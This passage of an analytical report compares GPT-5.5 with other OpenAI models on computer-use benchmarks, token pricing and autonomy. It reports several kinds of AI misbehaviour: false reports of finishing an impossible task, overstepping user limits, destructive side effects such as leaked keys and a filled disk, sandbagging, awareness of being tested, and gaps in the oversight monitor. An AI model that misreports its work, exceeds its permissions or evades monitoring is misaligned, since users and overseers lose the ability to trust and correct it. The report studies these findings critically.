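GPT-5.5 was no better than GPT-5.4 at this, and its score on important messages fell slightly, from 1.00 to 0.98. OpenAI does not give the number of cases, so the drop could be a single mistake in a set of 50. Both merged models did slightly better than the specialist on general confirmations.

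A score of 0.94 means GPT-5.5 got about six cases in a hundred wrong. OpenAI does not say how many of those errors were risky actions taken without permission and how many were unnecessary questions, which are annoying but harmless. The number of risky actions matters more to somebody who wants to leave the agent alone with an email account. The system card reports tests of accidental deletion separately.

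### Tasks that take an hour or more

By mid-2026 the best models scored above 80% on OSWorld-Verified, so XLANG Lab and its collaborators built a much harder successor. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks involving desktop programs and 31 specially built websites, including imitations of email, banking and team chat services.

In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must read the company's rules, collect amounts from receipts and bank records, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what the agent should claim. If the documents contradict each other, the agent should ask the user, played by another model, before submitting.

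Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, and agents are scored on them in two ways. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. Full completion counts only tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint, and Epoch AI uses this score in its chart of results. An expense claim with one wrong account code might earn a high partial score, but the company would still send it back.

In the benchmark's own evaluation, GPT-5.5 ran at xhigh effort with up to 500 steps per task. It fully completed 14 of the 108 tasks (13.0%) and had a partial score of 49.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% and had almost the same partial score, 48.9%. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% with a partial score of 54.8%. With so few tasks, the gap of five or six tasks between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could be partly luck. But OpenAI's near tie on the older benchmark clearly didn't turn into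 a lead on longer work.

GPT-5.5 also used the visible interface much less than Opus 4.7 did. It spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to software, while Opus 4.7 spent 37% on those methods and 37% on the interface. GPT-5.5's approach worked well when the underlying data was easy to reach. In a purchase-order task, however, it edited the raw contents of a spreadsheet file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals.

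Visual perception doesn't seem to have been GPT-5.5's main obstacle. On tasks that require visual precision, its partial score was 51.2%, compared with 43.9% for Opus 4.7. It scored lower than Opus 4.7 on tasks that require asking the user something, with 43.1% against 52.0%, but there were only six of these. The researchers found that agents more often failed by forgetting requirements, missing new messages, guessing when they should have asked, and not checking their work. None of the models they plotted completed any task that took people more than about two and three quarter hours.

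Some runs also had side effects that a test of confirmations might miss. One agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site and exposed a secret access key in one of the files. Another found that the computer had 398 megabytes free, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. In about a third of the 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the interface a user would see. That can be a harmless shortcut, but it can also skip a warning the software would have shown a user.

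### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in July, compared with 47.5% for GPT-5.5 and 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. These are partial scores, so they are not directly comparable with the 13% above. Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, labels them as partial and notes that OpenAI did not publish Sol's rate of full completion.

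Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, ran Sol separately and measured a partial score of 62.7% and a full completion rate of 27.3%, according to Steel.dev. Sol completed about twice as many tasks as GPT-5.5 had. Sol's score on MMMU Pro without tools rose by only 1.8 points, to 83.0%, so better vision probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

The smaller GPT-5.6 models were close to GPT-5.5 as well. Terra had a partial score of 50.2% and Luna 45.6%.

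*OSWORLD 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the older OSWorld-Verified, almost five points above GPT-5.5. The comparison isn't quite fair because Anthropic had changed its harness by then. Steel.dev warns that the newer results are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, and TechRadar reported 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 65.7%, about 3 points above the score OpenAI reported for it in July. OpenAI estimated from simulations that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. It also updated the Codex harness to speed up computer use. On Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Astra in the new harness finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as Sol in the old one.

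## Does GPT-5.5 use fewer tokens, and is it cheaper?

GPT-5.5 generates fewer tokens than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI doubled the price per token, so the same work at the same setting usually costs more. A broad set of tests cost about 20% more to run. Customers of one service who switched models paid 49 to 92% more per token. People can still save money by lowering the reasoning effort, because GPT-5.5 at medium effort did as well on those tests as GPT-5.4 did at its highest setting.

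### What OpenAI claimed

OpenAI wrote at launch that, compared with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 uses "significantly fewer tokens to complete the same Codex tasks." It also said that GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 with fewer tokens on all three coding tests in the launch table. The launch text doesn't give the size of either reduction or identify the Codex tasks.

OpenAI also wrote that it had tuned Codex so that GPT-5.5 gives better results with fewer tokens "for most users", so some may need more. The wording is hard to quantify. In March, OpenAI had used the same phrase, "significantly fewer tokens", to compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. In the GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI doesn't compare the model's token use with that of GPT-5.3-Codex, its last specialist coding model.

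### Where the 40% comes from

The token figure people usually quote comes from Artificial Analysis, not OpenAI. Its article *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort used about 40% fewer output tokens than GPT-5.4 across the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. At the time, the index combined ten tests, including physics problems, factual recall, long documents and customer service. Only two, SciCode and Terminal-Bench Hard, were mainly about programming.

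Some blogs have presented this as a Codex result. CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, wrote that OpenAI claims about 40% fewer output tokens for Codex and agentic tasks. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give that figure, and the saving on real Codex work could be larger or smaller than 40%.

### Twice the price, 0.6 times the tokens

GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. GPT-5.5 costs $5 and $30. With both prices doubled, a customer has to use half as many tokens to pay the same as before. A 40% cut isn't enough:

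2 × 0.6 = 1.2, or 20% more.

Artificial Analysis measured almost exactly that, with the cost of running the whole index up by about 20%.

The calculation works only because output made up most of the index's cost. These are mostly short questions on which the model reasons for a long time. For other work, and assuming the amount of input stays the same, the formula is

new cost ÷ old cost = 2 × (1 − s × r)

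where s is the share of the old bill that went on output and r is the cut in output tokens. With r at 40%, a customer who had spent everything on output pays 1.2 times as much. One who had spent half on output pays 1.6 times as much, and at a quarter it is 1.8.

### The bill for a coding session

Coding agents are near the expensive end of that range because the harness sends the whole history with every request. For both models, OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for the part of the prompt it has already processed and cached, but that part is large.

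Take the run from the first chapter, with 100 requests and 1,000 tokens of new history at each step. The first request has nothing to reuse, the second reuses 1,000 tokens and the hundredth reuses 99,000, which adds up to 4.95 million cached tokens. Suppose GPT-5.4 also generates 300 output tokens per step, or 30,000 in all, and GPT-5.5 generates 40% fewer. OpenAI calculates the price of a request by multiplying each kind of token by its own rate and adding the results:

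| | GPT-5.4 tokens | GPT-5.4 cost | GPT-5.5 tokens | GPT-5.5 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 4,950,000 | $1.24 | 4,950,000 | $2.48 |
| New input | 100,000 | $0.25 | 100,000 | $0.50 |
| Output | 30,000 | $0.45 | 18,000 | $0.54 |
| Total | | $1.94 | | $3.52 |

The bill rises by 81%, even though GPT-5.5 generated 40% less text. Output was less than a quarter of the cost to begin with, so cutting it helps very little. (Caching is still well worth having. Without it the GPT-5.5 session would cost almost $26.)

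Finishing in fewer steps would help much more. The cached total grows roughly with the square of the number of requests, so cutting the steps from 100 to 80 reduces it by 36%. If GPT-5.5 did the job in 80 steps with the same 18,000 output tokens, the session would cost $2.52. At about 65 steps, it would cost no more than with GPT-5.4. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 often needs fewer retries, which should reduce the number of steps, but it didn't publish step counts, which would have been more useful to programmers than output token counts.

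### A bigger jump from GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.3-Codex* lists the last separate Codex model at $1.75 per million input tokens, $0.175 per million cached input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. GPT-5.5 therefore costs 2.9 times as much per input token and 2.1 times as much per output token. It would have to use 65% fewer input tokens and 53% fewer output tokens to cost the same.

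At those prices, the session above would cost $1.46 with GPT-5.3-Codex if that model used as many tokens as GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.5, the session costs 2.4 times as much. This is only an illustration, since nobody has published token counts for the two models on the same Codex tasks, but it helps explain why users on OpenAI's forum complained that their allowances ran out sooner with the newer models.

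The merger itself probably didn't cause the price increases. GPT-5.2, the previous generation's general model, had the same three prices as GPT-5.3-Codex, so OpenAI had not been offering programmers a discount for using a specialized coding model. Prices rose with the new generations, increasing modestly with GPT-5.4 and doubling with GPT-5.5.

### What customers paid

The best evidence from real use comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. In *GPT-5.5 Price Increase*, Summerville (2026) looked at customers who had used GPT-5.4 more than any other model and then switched to GPT-5.5. He compared their requests on 21–23 April, just before the launch, with those on 25–28 April. He left out requests with images or other media and grouped the rest by prompt length.

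| Prompt length (tokens) | Change in median reply length | Change in cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | +7% | +92% |
| 2,000–10,000 | +52% | +69% |
| 10,000–25,000 | −32% | +51% |
| 25,000–50,000 | −19% | +62% |
| 50,000–128,000 | −28% | +49% |
| Over 128,000 | −34% | +85% |

GPT-5.5 gave shorter replies only to prompts longer than 10,000 tokens. Coding agents soon reach that length, so programmers should see some benefit. But the last row shows the same problem as the worked example. The median reply to the longest prompts fell from 215 tokens to 143, yet the cost rose by 85%. At list prices, 143 output tokens cost about 0.4 cents, while reading 128,000 tokens from the cache costs 6.4 cents.

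The second row is odd because the cost per token rose by only 69%, when doubled prices and longer replies should have at least doubled it. Something else must have changed between the two periods, perhaps the share of input that came from the cache or the lengths of the longest replies, which a median doesn't reflect. The comparison is therefore not quite as controlled as Summerville presents it. The second period also lasted only four days and began two days after launch, when people may have been trying the new model on unusual jobs.

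A more important limitation is that he measured the cost per million tokens, not per finished job. Customers who needed fewer requests with GPT-5.5 would have seen their total bills rise by less than the table suggests, but the data don't show whether customers needed fewer tokens for the same work.

GitHub's prices for Copilot rose by far more. Copilot gave subscribers a number of "premium requests", and GitHub (2026) counted each request to GPT-5.5 as 7.5 of them, which it described as promotional pricing. A request to GPT-5.4 counted as one until June, when GitHub raised it to six, according to Notebookcheck. For a few weeks, Copilot users therefore paid 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, although OpenAI charged only twice as much per token. The later increase for GPT-5.4 suggests that one premium request had been too low a price for an agent's work, so the ratio is better evidence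 about GitHub's pricing than about the model's cost.

### Saving money with lower effort

These comparisons use similar settings for both models. Developers can also run GPT-5.5 at a lower reasoning effort, which gives much more favourable results.

Artificial Analysis tested GPT-5.5 at every effort level. At medium effort, it scored the same on the Intelligence Index as Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting, and running the index cost about $1,200, compared with $4,800 for Opus. At low effort, it came close to Opus 4.7 with reasoning switched off and cost about $500, compared with $1,000 for Opus. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched GPT-5.5's medium-effort score for about $900.

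GPT-5.5 costs more than GPT-5.4 at the same effort level but less for the same score. At xhigh, GPT-5.5 cost roughly $3,400, about 30% less than Opus 4.7 and about 20% more than GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 cost around $2,800. Before the launch, OpenAI's best score on the index was tied with those of Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 at medium effort therefore matched GPT-5.4's top score for less than half the cost.

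It's unclear how far this applies to programming. OpenAI ran its published coding tests at xhigh and gave no scores for medium, so programmers can't tell from those results how much ability they would lose by lowering the effort. In the long session above, less reasoning would also do little to reduce the cost of cached input. Lowering the effort should save the most on hard problems with a short history, where reasoning makes up most of the bill.

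Lowering GPT-5.5's reasoning effort shortens the wait. Artificial Analysis measured 39 seconds before the answer began at xhigh, under 13 at high, and under 6 at medium.

### Fewer tokens and faster tokens

OpenAI reported an improvement only in the number of tokens GPT-5.5 generates. The model takes as long per token as GPT-5.4 in real use, so any time it saves on generation has to come from generating fewer tokens.

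In the example session, 30,000 output tokens at an assumed 50 tokens a second take ten minutes, and 18,000 take six. The time spent running tests stays the same. But in one outside test, Vals AI's run of Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 took more than twice as long per task as GPT-5.4.

In Codex, fast mode generates tokens 1.5 times as fast for 2.5 times the cost. It would cut the session's generation time from six minutes to four and, at API prices, raise its cost from $3.52 to about $8.80. That is a lot to pay to save two minutes, unless someone is waiting for the result. Developers who can wait can use Batch or Flex, two slower kinds of API processing that OpenAI offers at half the standard price.

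OpenAI had to change how it runs its models to keep GPT-5.5 as fast as GPT-5.4. It had been splitting the requests on each chip into a fixed number of chunks to share the work among the chip's cores. A fixed number works well for some mixtures of long and short requests but wastes capacity on others. According to OpenAI, Codex analysed several weeks of traffic and wrote new rules for dividing the work, which raised token generation speed by more than 20%. The change doesn't affect how many tokens a task needs, and users presumably saw no speedup from it, since GPT-5.5 is only as fast as GPT-5.4.

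### Tokens and prices after GPT-5.5

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, kept GPT-5.5's list prices in July and used almost as many tokens. Artificial Analysis counted 15,000 output tokens per task on its index, compared with 16,000 for GPT-5.5. The cheaper GPT-5.6 models did more to lower costs. Terra, the middle size, launched eleven weeks after GPT-5.5 at $2.50 and $15, the same price as GPT-5.4 and half the price of GPT-5.5. It scored about the same as GPT-5.5 on both the general index and the coding index.

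With GPT-5.6, OpenAI also began charging 1.25 times the normal input rate to put text into the cache. It still takes 90% off when it reuses those tokens. The charge adds only about 12 cents to the example session, because the harness writes each piece of history to the cache once and reads it many times.

There was also some evidence of shorter runs. Lovable, which uses AI to build apps for its customers, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6 took roughly 25% fewer steps than its previous model. In the example, going from 100 steps to 75 would remove 44% of the cached input. OpenAI's *How GPT-5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) also describes savings in the harness. Codex now cuts off a tool's output at 10,000 tokens unless the model asks for more, so a very long test log is no longer resent in full with every later request.

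The same post reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the low-level code that runs OpenAI's models, which helped cut the cost of serving them by 20%. Sol also improved the small "draft" model that guesses several tokens ahead for the main model to check at once, making token generation over 15% more efficient. A day later, OpenAI lowered Terra's prices to $2 and $12 and those of Luna, the smallest model, to $0.20 and $1.20. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) also announces a better Fast mode for Sol, which is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, reports that a promotion lowered Sol's prices to $4 and $20 on 21 August.

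GPT-6 Astra returned to GPT-5.5's approach of using fewer tokens at a higher price. In September, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for it. On coding tasks, it used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol but cost about 15% more per task, at $7.09, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Its prices were 2.5 times Sol's, so the cost per task would have fallen by 17% if it had used two thirds fewer tokens of every kind. Since the cost rose, the reduction must have been smaller for the kinds of tokens that made up most of the bill.

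Later that month, GPT-6.1 Sol did the opposite, using 10 to 30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol, the model it replaced after a week, but costing less to run. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) lists its cost as $0.72 per task on the general index, compared with $1.05 for GPT-6 Sol and $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol. (GPT-5.6 Sol had cost $1.04 in July, but the index had changed since then, so only figures from the same version are comparable.) On the coding index, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3 points higher at the xhigh reasoning setting than at max, which is more expensive.

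In November, OpenAI again promised better results with fewer output tokens in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that Astra's coding score stayed level and Sol's fell 3 points. For programmers, the most useful change may have been the price of cached input, which fell from $1.00 to $0.40 for Astra.

The last column below shows what the example session would cost on each model with the token counts assumed for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6 and later, this includes the charge for cache writes. Newer models would use different numbers of tokens, so the column compares prices, not efficiency.

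| Model and launch | Input | Cached input | Output | Example session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | $5 | $0.50 | $30 | $3.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $5 | $0.50 | $30 | $3.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $7.10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (September) | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $0.93 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $3.70 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $0.93 |

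By the autumn, a programmer could run the session on a general model for less than the $1.46 it would have cost with GPT-5.3-Codex.

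## Does GPT-5.5 do more with less guidance?

GPT-5.5 probably needs less guidance than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI has published very little that measures the difference. The best figure comes from a customer-service test. Most of the other evidence is praise that OpenAI chose to publish.

The extra independence also has drawbacks. In replays of real coding sessions, GPT-5.5 overstepped its instructions slightly more often than GPT-5.4. An outside group found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

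### Four claims in one

Greg Brockman told reporters at the launch briefing that GPT-5.5 was special for "how much more it can do with less guidance", Quartz reported. He said the model could look at an unclear problem and work out the next step.

Suppose a programmer types "the export is broken, please fix it" and goes to lunch. To do this well, the model has to:

- infer what the programmer wants, including which export is meant and what a working one looks like
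- ask only the questions it can't answer by looking at the code
- keep working without a reminder
- check that the export works before reporting success.

OpenAI makes almost the same four claims in its system card. It says that GPT-5.5 understands the task earlier, asks for less guidance, checks its work and keeps going until it has finished. It gives no figures for any of them.

Asking fewer questions is an improvement only if the model guesses right, and agents on OSWorld 2.0 often guessed when they should have asked.

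OpenAI had made similar promises before. In March, it said GPT-5.4 would deliver what users wanted "with less back and forth". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) includes a customer's remark that GPT-5.2 could work from "a simple, one-line prompt".

### A long prompt is also guidance

Brockman gave the example of a mathematics professor who built an algebraic geometry app from a single prompt in 11 minutes, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026). The professor was Bartosz Naskręcki of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, and OpenAI published his prompt.

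The prompt contains a lot of guidance. It names the theorem the app should use and describes the contents of the main window and the side panel. It also specifies how the user should rotate and zoom the shapes, where a menu of sliders should appear, and which documents to write alongside the code. GPT-5.5 evidently carried out these detailed instructions without further help, but the example provides little evidence of how it handles vague requests.

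Another demonstration in the launch post has the same problem. GPT-5.5 built a 3D view of the Artemis II Moon mission, but the user had supplied a picture of the finished app and told the model to test its work thoroughly. So the demonstration isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 checks its work without being told to.

### What the early testers reported

In OpenAI's launch post, Dan Shipper of Every describes spending days on a bug after launching an app, before one of his best engineers rewrote part of the system. He later tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the broken version of the code to see whether they would arrive at the same kind of rewrite, and only GPT-5.5 did.

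Both models started from the same code, and Shipper had a good solution to compare their results with. But the comparison covers only one bug. OpenAI does not give the prompts or the number of attempts, and Shipper himself judged whether the rewrites were similar. He already knew the answer, so he could easily have hinted at it in the prompts. The post does not mention whether he tried GPT-5.3-Codex.

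Pietro Schirano, chief executive of the design company MagicPath, used GPT-5.5 to merge a branch (a separate line of development) into the main code. The branch contained hundreds of changes, and the main code had also changed substantially. Such merges require deciding how to combine conflicting edits. GPT-5.5 completed the merge in one attempt, in about 20 minutes. OpenAI doesn't report how another model did on the same merge, or whether anyone found mistakes later.

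In the third case, an engineer asked GPT-5.5 to redesign the comment system of a shared text editor and came back to a series of 12 changes that was "nearly complete". That is a lot of work from one request, but the account doesn't include how long the engineer needed to finish it. Other senior engineers told OpenAI that the model anticipated what would need testing and review without explicit prompting. This is the most direct testimony about checking, but it includes no examples or counts.

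OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 "trusted early-access partners" before the release. It hasn't explained how it chose them or how many were disappointed. The launch post names seven outside users, all enthusiastic. Some have business ties to OpenAI. For example, an engineer at Nvidia, which makes the systems the model runs on, compared losing access to GPT-5.5 to losing a limb.

Testers praised the previous model in similar terms. In March, one company told OpenAI that GPT-5.4 worked through ambiguous problems without second-guessing itself, and Zapier, which connects business software, called it the most persistent model so far. The enthusiasm for GPT-5.5 may be deserved, but customers who agree to appear in a launch post nearly always praise the product.

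The independent reports in OpenAI's forum are less flattering, and include the complaint that GPT-5.5 added things to a written specification and took shortcuts.

### Tau2-bench and the missing instruction

Tau2-bench Telecom comes closest to measuring whether GPT-5.5 does more with less guidance. The tested model plays a support agent for a phone company, and another model plays the customer. The agent can use tools to do things like look up an account, but the customer can also act. If a phone has no signal, for example, the agent may have to talk the customer through changing a setting.

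With the benchmark's original prompts, GPT-5.5 scored 98.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 92.8%. But OpenAI had reported 98.9% for GPT-5.4 in March, which would put it slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 if the two scores were directly comparable.

| Model and date of result | Score | Extra instruction in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 98.7% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 98.9% | Not stated |
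| GPT-5.4, April 2026 | 92.8% | No |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 98.0% | No |

OpenAI had probably adjusted the prompt for GPT-5.4's first result. For GPT-5.2, it disclosed adding "a brief, generally helpful instruction" to improve the score. The GPT-5.4 announcement has no such note, but GPT-5.4's first score was almost the same as GPT-5.2's, and it fell by 6.1 points when OpenAI went back to the original prompts. The model playing the customer may also have changed, since OpenAI used GPT-4.1 in April but did not name the model it used in March.

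If the prompt explains the drop, the test comes close to measuring Brockman's claim. GPT-5.4 needed a hint to get nearly everything right, while GPT-5.5 came within a point of that score without one. On the original prompts, the failure rate fell from about 7% with GPT-5.4 to 2% with GPT-5.5.

The test is still narrow because a support agent's job is to question the customer, so a high score doesn't show that the model can work without asking questions. OpenAI gave no margin of error and no score for GPT-5.3-Codex. It also left out other companies' results because those companies had adjusted their prompts.

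GeneBench tests data analysis in genetics. According to OpenAI, its problems come with minimal guidance and ambiguous or faulty data, and many would take an expert several days. GPT-5.5 scored 25.0%, up from 19.0% for GPT-5.4. That is a clear improvement if the gap isn't due to chance, but GPT-5.5 still failed most of the test.

OpenAI's better-known test of office work, GDPval, can't help here because its tasks are well specified by design.

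### How long can GPT-5.5 work alone?

Michael Truell, who runs the coding company Cursor, told OpenAI that GPT-5.5 stays on task "for significantly longer without stopping early" than GPT-5.4. He gave no times. OpenAI had reported runs of many hours for earlier Codex models, but the launch post for GPT-5.5 contains no comparable figure. The only run times in the post are Naskręcki's 11 minutes and Schirano's 20.

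Running time is a poor measure anyway, since a slow model runs for longer than a fast one, and a model that is stuck may run for longest of all. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the difficulty of the work instead. It pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

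chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b controls how quickly the model's chances fall as tasks get longer. h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. It doesn't mean that a model can run by itself for two hours, as people often assume, and an agent usually finishes several times faster than a person when it succeeds. Results also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved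 another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

In May 2026, METR listed GPT-5.5 among the models it had no estimate for. Even an estimate would test only part of Brockman's claim, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

OpenAI's own evidence on long tasks is mixed. It tested GPT-5.5 on bugs from its internal research and roughly estimated how long each would have taken an experienced researcher. GPT-5.5 was less reliable on bugs with longer estimates, even though OpenAI counted any help that would have unblocked the researcher, including a partial explanation.

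The system card also mentions "observed limits in coherence and goal sustenance during internal usage". OpenAI cites these limits as a reason to think GPT-5.5 couldn't copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage its research. Both would be much harder than an ordinary coding job, so the remark doesn't contradict Truell. But it is more cautious than the launch post, where OpenAI tells users to trust GPT-5.5 to keep going.

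Newer models still have trouble with open-ended work. In November, METR had models design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a good test is closer to Brockman's "unclear problem" than fixing a bug with a known answer is.

### Undoing its own changes

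An agent working alone can also do damage. Suppose Codex has spent an hour changing 30 files while the user edited three of them. If the user then asks Codex to undo its changes, restoring all 30 files to their earlier state would be quick, but it would also erase the user's edits.

OpenAI tested this kind of situation for the system card. In the table, 1.00 would be a perfect score.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
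|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Reverted its own changes perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Preserved the user's work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.5 became far better at undoing its own changes, with perfect reversions rising from 0.18 to 0.52. Its score for protecting the user's work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57, so it still failed in more than two cases in five. OpenAI chose long and difficult sessions for the last two tests, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use. Even so, a user who edits files alongside the agent should save a copy before asking it to undo anything.

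GPT-5.3-Codex, the last specialized coding model, did much worse than either merged model, scoring 0.01 on reversion and 0.08 on preserving work. The newer models gave programmers a bigger improvement here than on most coding benchmarks. The merger may have contributed little to that improvement, because OpenAI trained its agents specifically to revert their own changes while protecting simulated user work, and it could have trained another Codex model the same way.

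OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) discloses that the company had tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompting to stop them from overwriting data. GPT-5.5's score of 0.90 on the first test therefore depended partly on additional guidance. A developer who runs GPT-5.5 in another harness, without those instructions, may get worse results.

### Replaying real coding sessions

OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on its employees' real coding work. It took the opening parts of recorded sessions and had each model continue from the same point. Because the models couldn't safely act on live systems, OpenAI built a simulator that had access to the code as it stood at the time and supplied the results of tool calls. When GPT-5.4 was shown pairs of real and simulated sessions, it identified the real one 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

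A monitoring model then looked for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what the user wanted or allowed, and rated the severity of each case from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but nearly all of the cases were of low severity. The rate at severity 3 was 0.01% for both models, and the monitor rated no cases at 4.

OpenAI sorted the flagged cases into recurring patterns to see what had changed. Among those that became significantly more common, GPT-5.5:

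- treated work that already existed as its own
- ignored the user's limits on what kind of code it could change
- took action when the user was only asking a question.

As an example of the last pattern, someone might ask why a function loads the same file twice and find that the model has rewritten the function instead of explaining it. A model that does more without asking first will sometimes do this. The user in OpenAI's forum had complained of much the same fault.

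OpenAI tested the monitor on 21 real transcripts that people had rated as severity 3, and it gave them at least a 3 in 97.6% of checks. On 63 borderline cases, the figure was 69%. OpenAI then removed the description of a category from the monitor's instructions to simulate misbehaviour nobody had anticipated. Fewer than half of the severity 3 cases still received a 3, although 95% received at least a 2. Reviewers at OpenAI mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they could miss a new kind of serious misbehaviour.

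The sessions also came from OpenAI's own staff, whose work may differ a lot from that of other programmers, so the results are better for comparing the two models than for predicting how often a customer will have a problem. Although GPT-5.5 took more initiative, it was no better than GPT-5.4 at stopping to ask for confirmation during computer use.

### False claims of success

A user who leaves an agent to work alone relies on its final report. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. In 29% of attempts, the model lied about having completed it. The rate was 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

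This is the worst result for GPT-5.5 in the system card's section on Apollo's tests. It is also an old problem, since OpenAI had already trained codex-1 to admit when it couldn't finish a job. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts Apollo made, but if there were 100 for each model, a 22-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Most real tasks are possible, so the result doesn't mean that 29% of GPT-5.5's success reports are false. The danger is greatest when something like a missing file or a discontinued service makes a task impossible and nobody has told the agent. A user who gives more guidance might point out the problem, but an agent working alone has to report it, so the user should check the test results instead of relying on the agent's summary.

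Apollo's other findings were more reassuring, though some are hard to interpret. Apollo looked for covert action, which it defines as strategically misrepresenting, leaving out or hiding information that users or developers would consider important. GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions in these tests, except on the impossible task.

Apollo also tested for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In one experiment, GPT-5.5 had an incentive to score below 50% but scored 99.6%. However, in 52% of the attempts, its written reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that it might be in an alignment test, and the model sometimes named the type of test. GPT-5.5 was also the first OpenAI model Apollo had evaluated that did not sandbag on any of a group of tasks called deferred subversion.

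In 22.1% of attempts across Apollo's evaluations, GPT-5.5 wrote that it might be being tested, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.3-Codex. A model that detects a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

GPT-5.5 also scored higher on Apollo's tests of sabotage ability, averaging 0.67 against 0.61 for the strongest earlier model, though these tests don't measure how likely a model is to attempt sabotage. Overall, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) than the earlier models it tested.

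### What the 86% hallucination rate counts

Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience, the factual-recall test in its Intelligence Index. This means that, of the questions GPT-5.5 didn't get right, it answered 86% wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know. The rate leaves out correct answers, so it doesn't mean that most of the model's answers were false.

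The hallucination rate is best read as a measure of how readily a model guesses when it lacks the correct answer. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, a hallucination rate of 86% means that it gives a wrong answer to about 34 of the other 40 and declines to answer about six. A model that gets 30 right, gives 42 wrong answers and declines 28 has a rate of only 60%, even though it makes more false statements.

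Other evidence on accuracy is more favourable. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. But its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because it tended to make more claims in each one. Leigh-Ann Russell, chief information officer of the bank BNY, told Goldman that GPT-5.5 had "a really impressive hallucination resistance".

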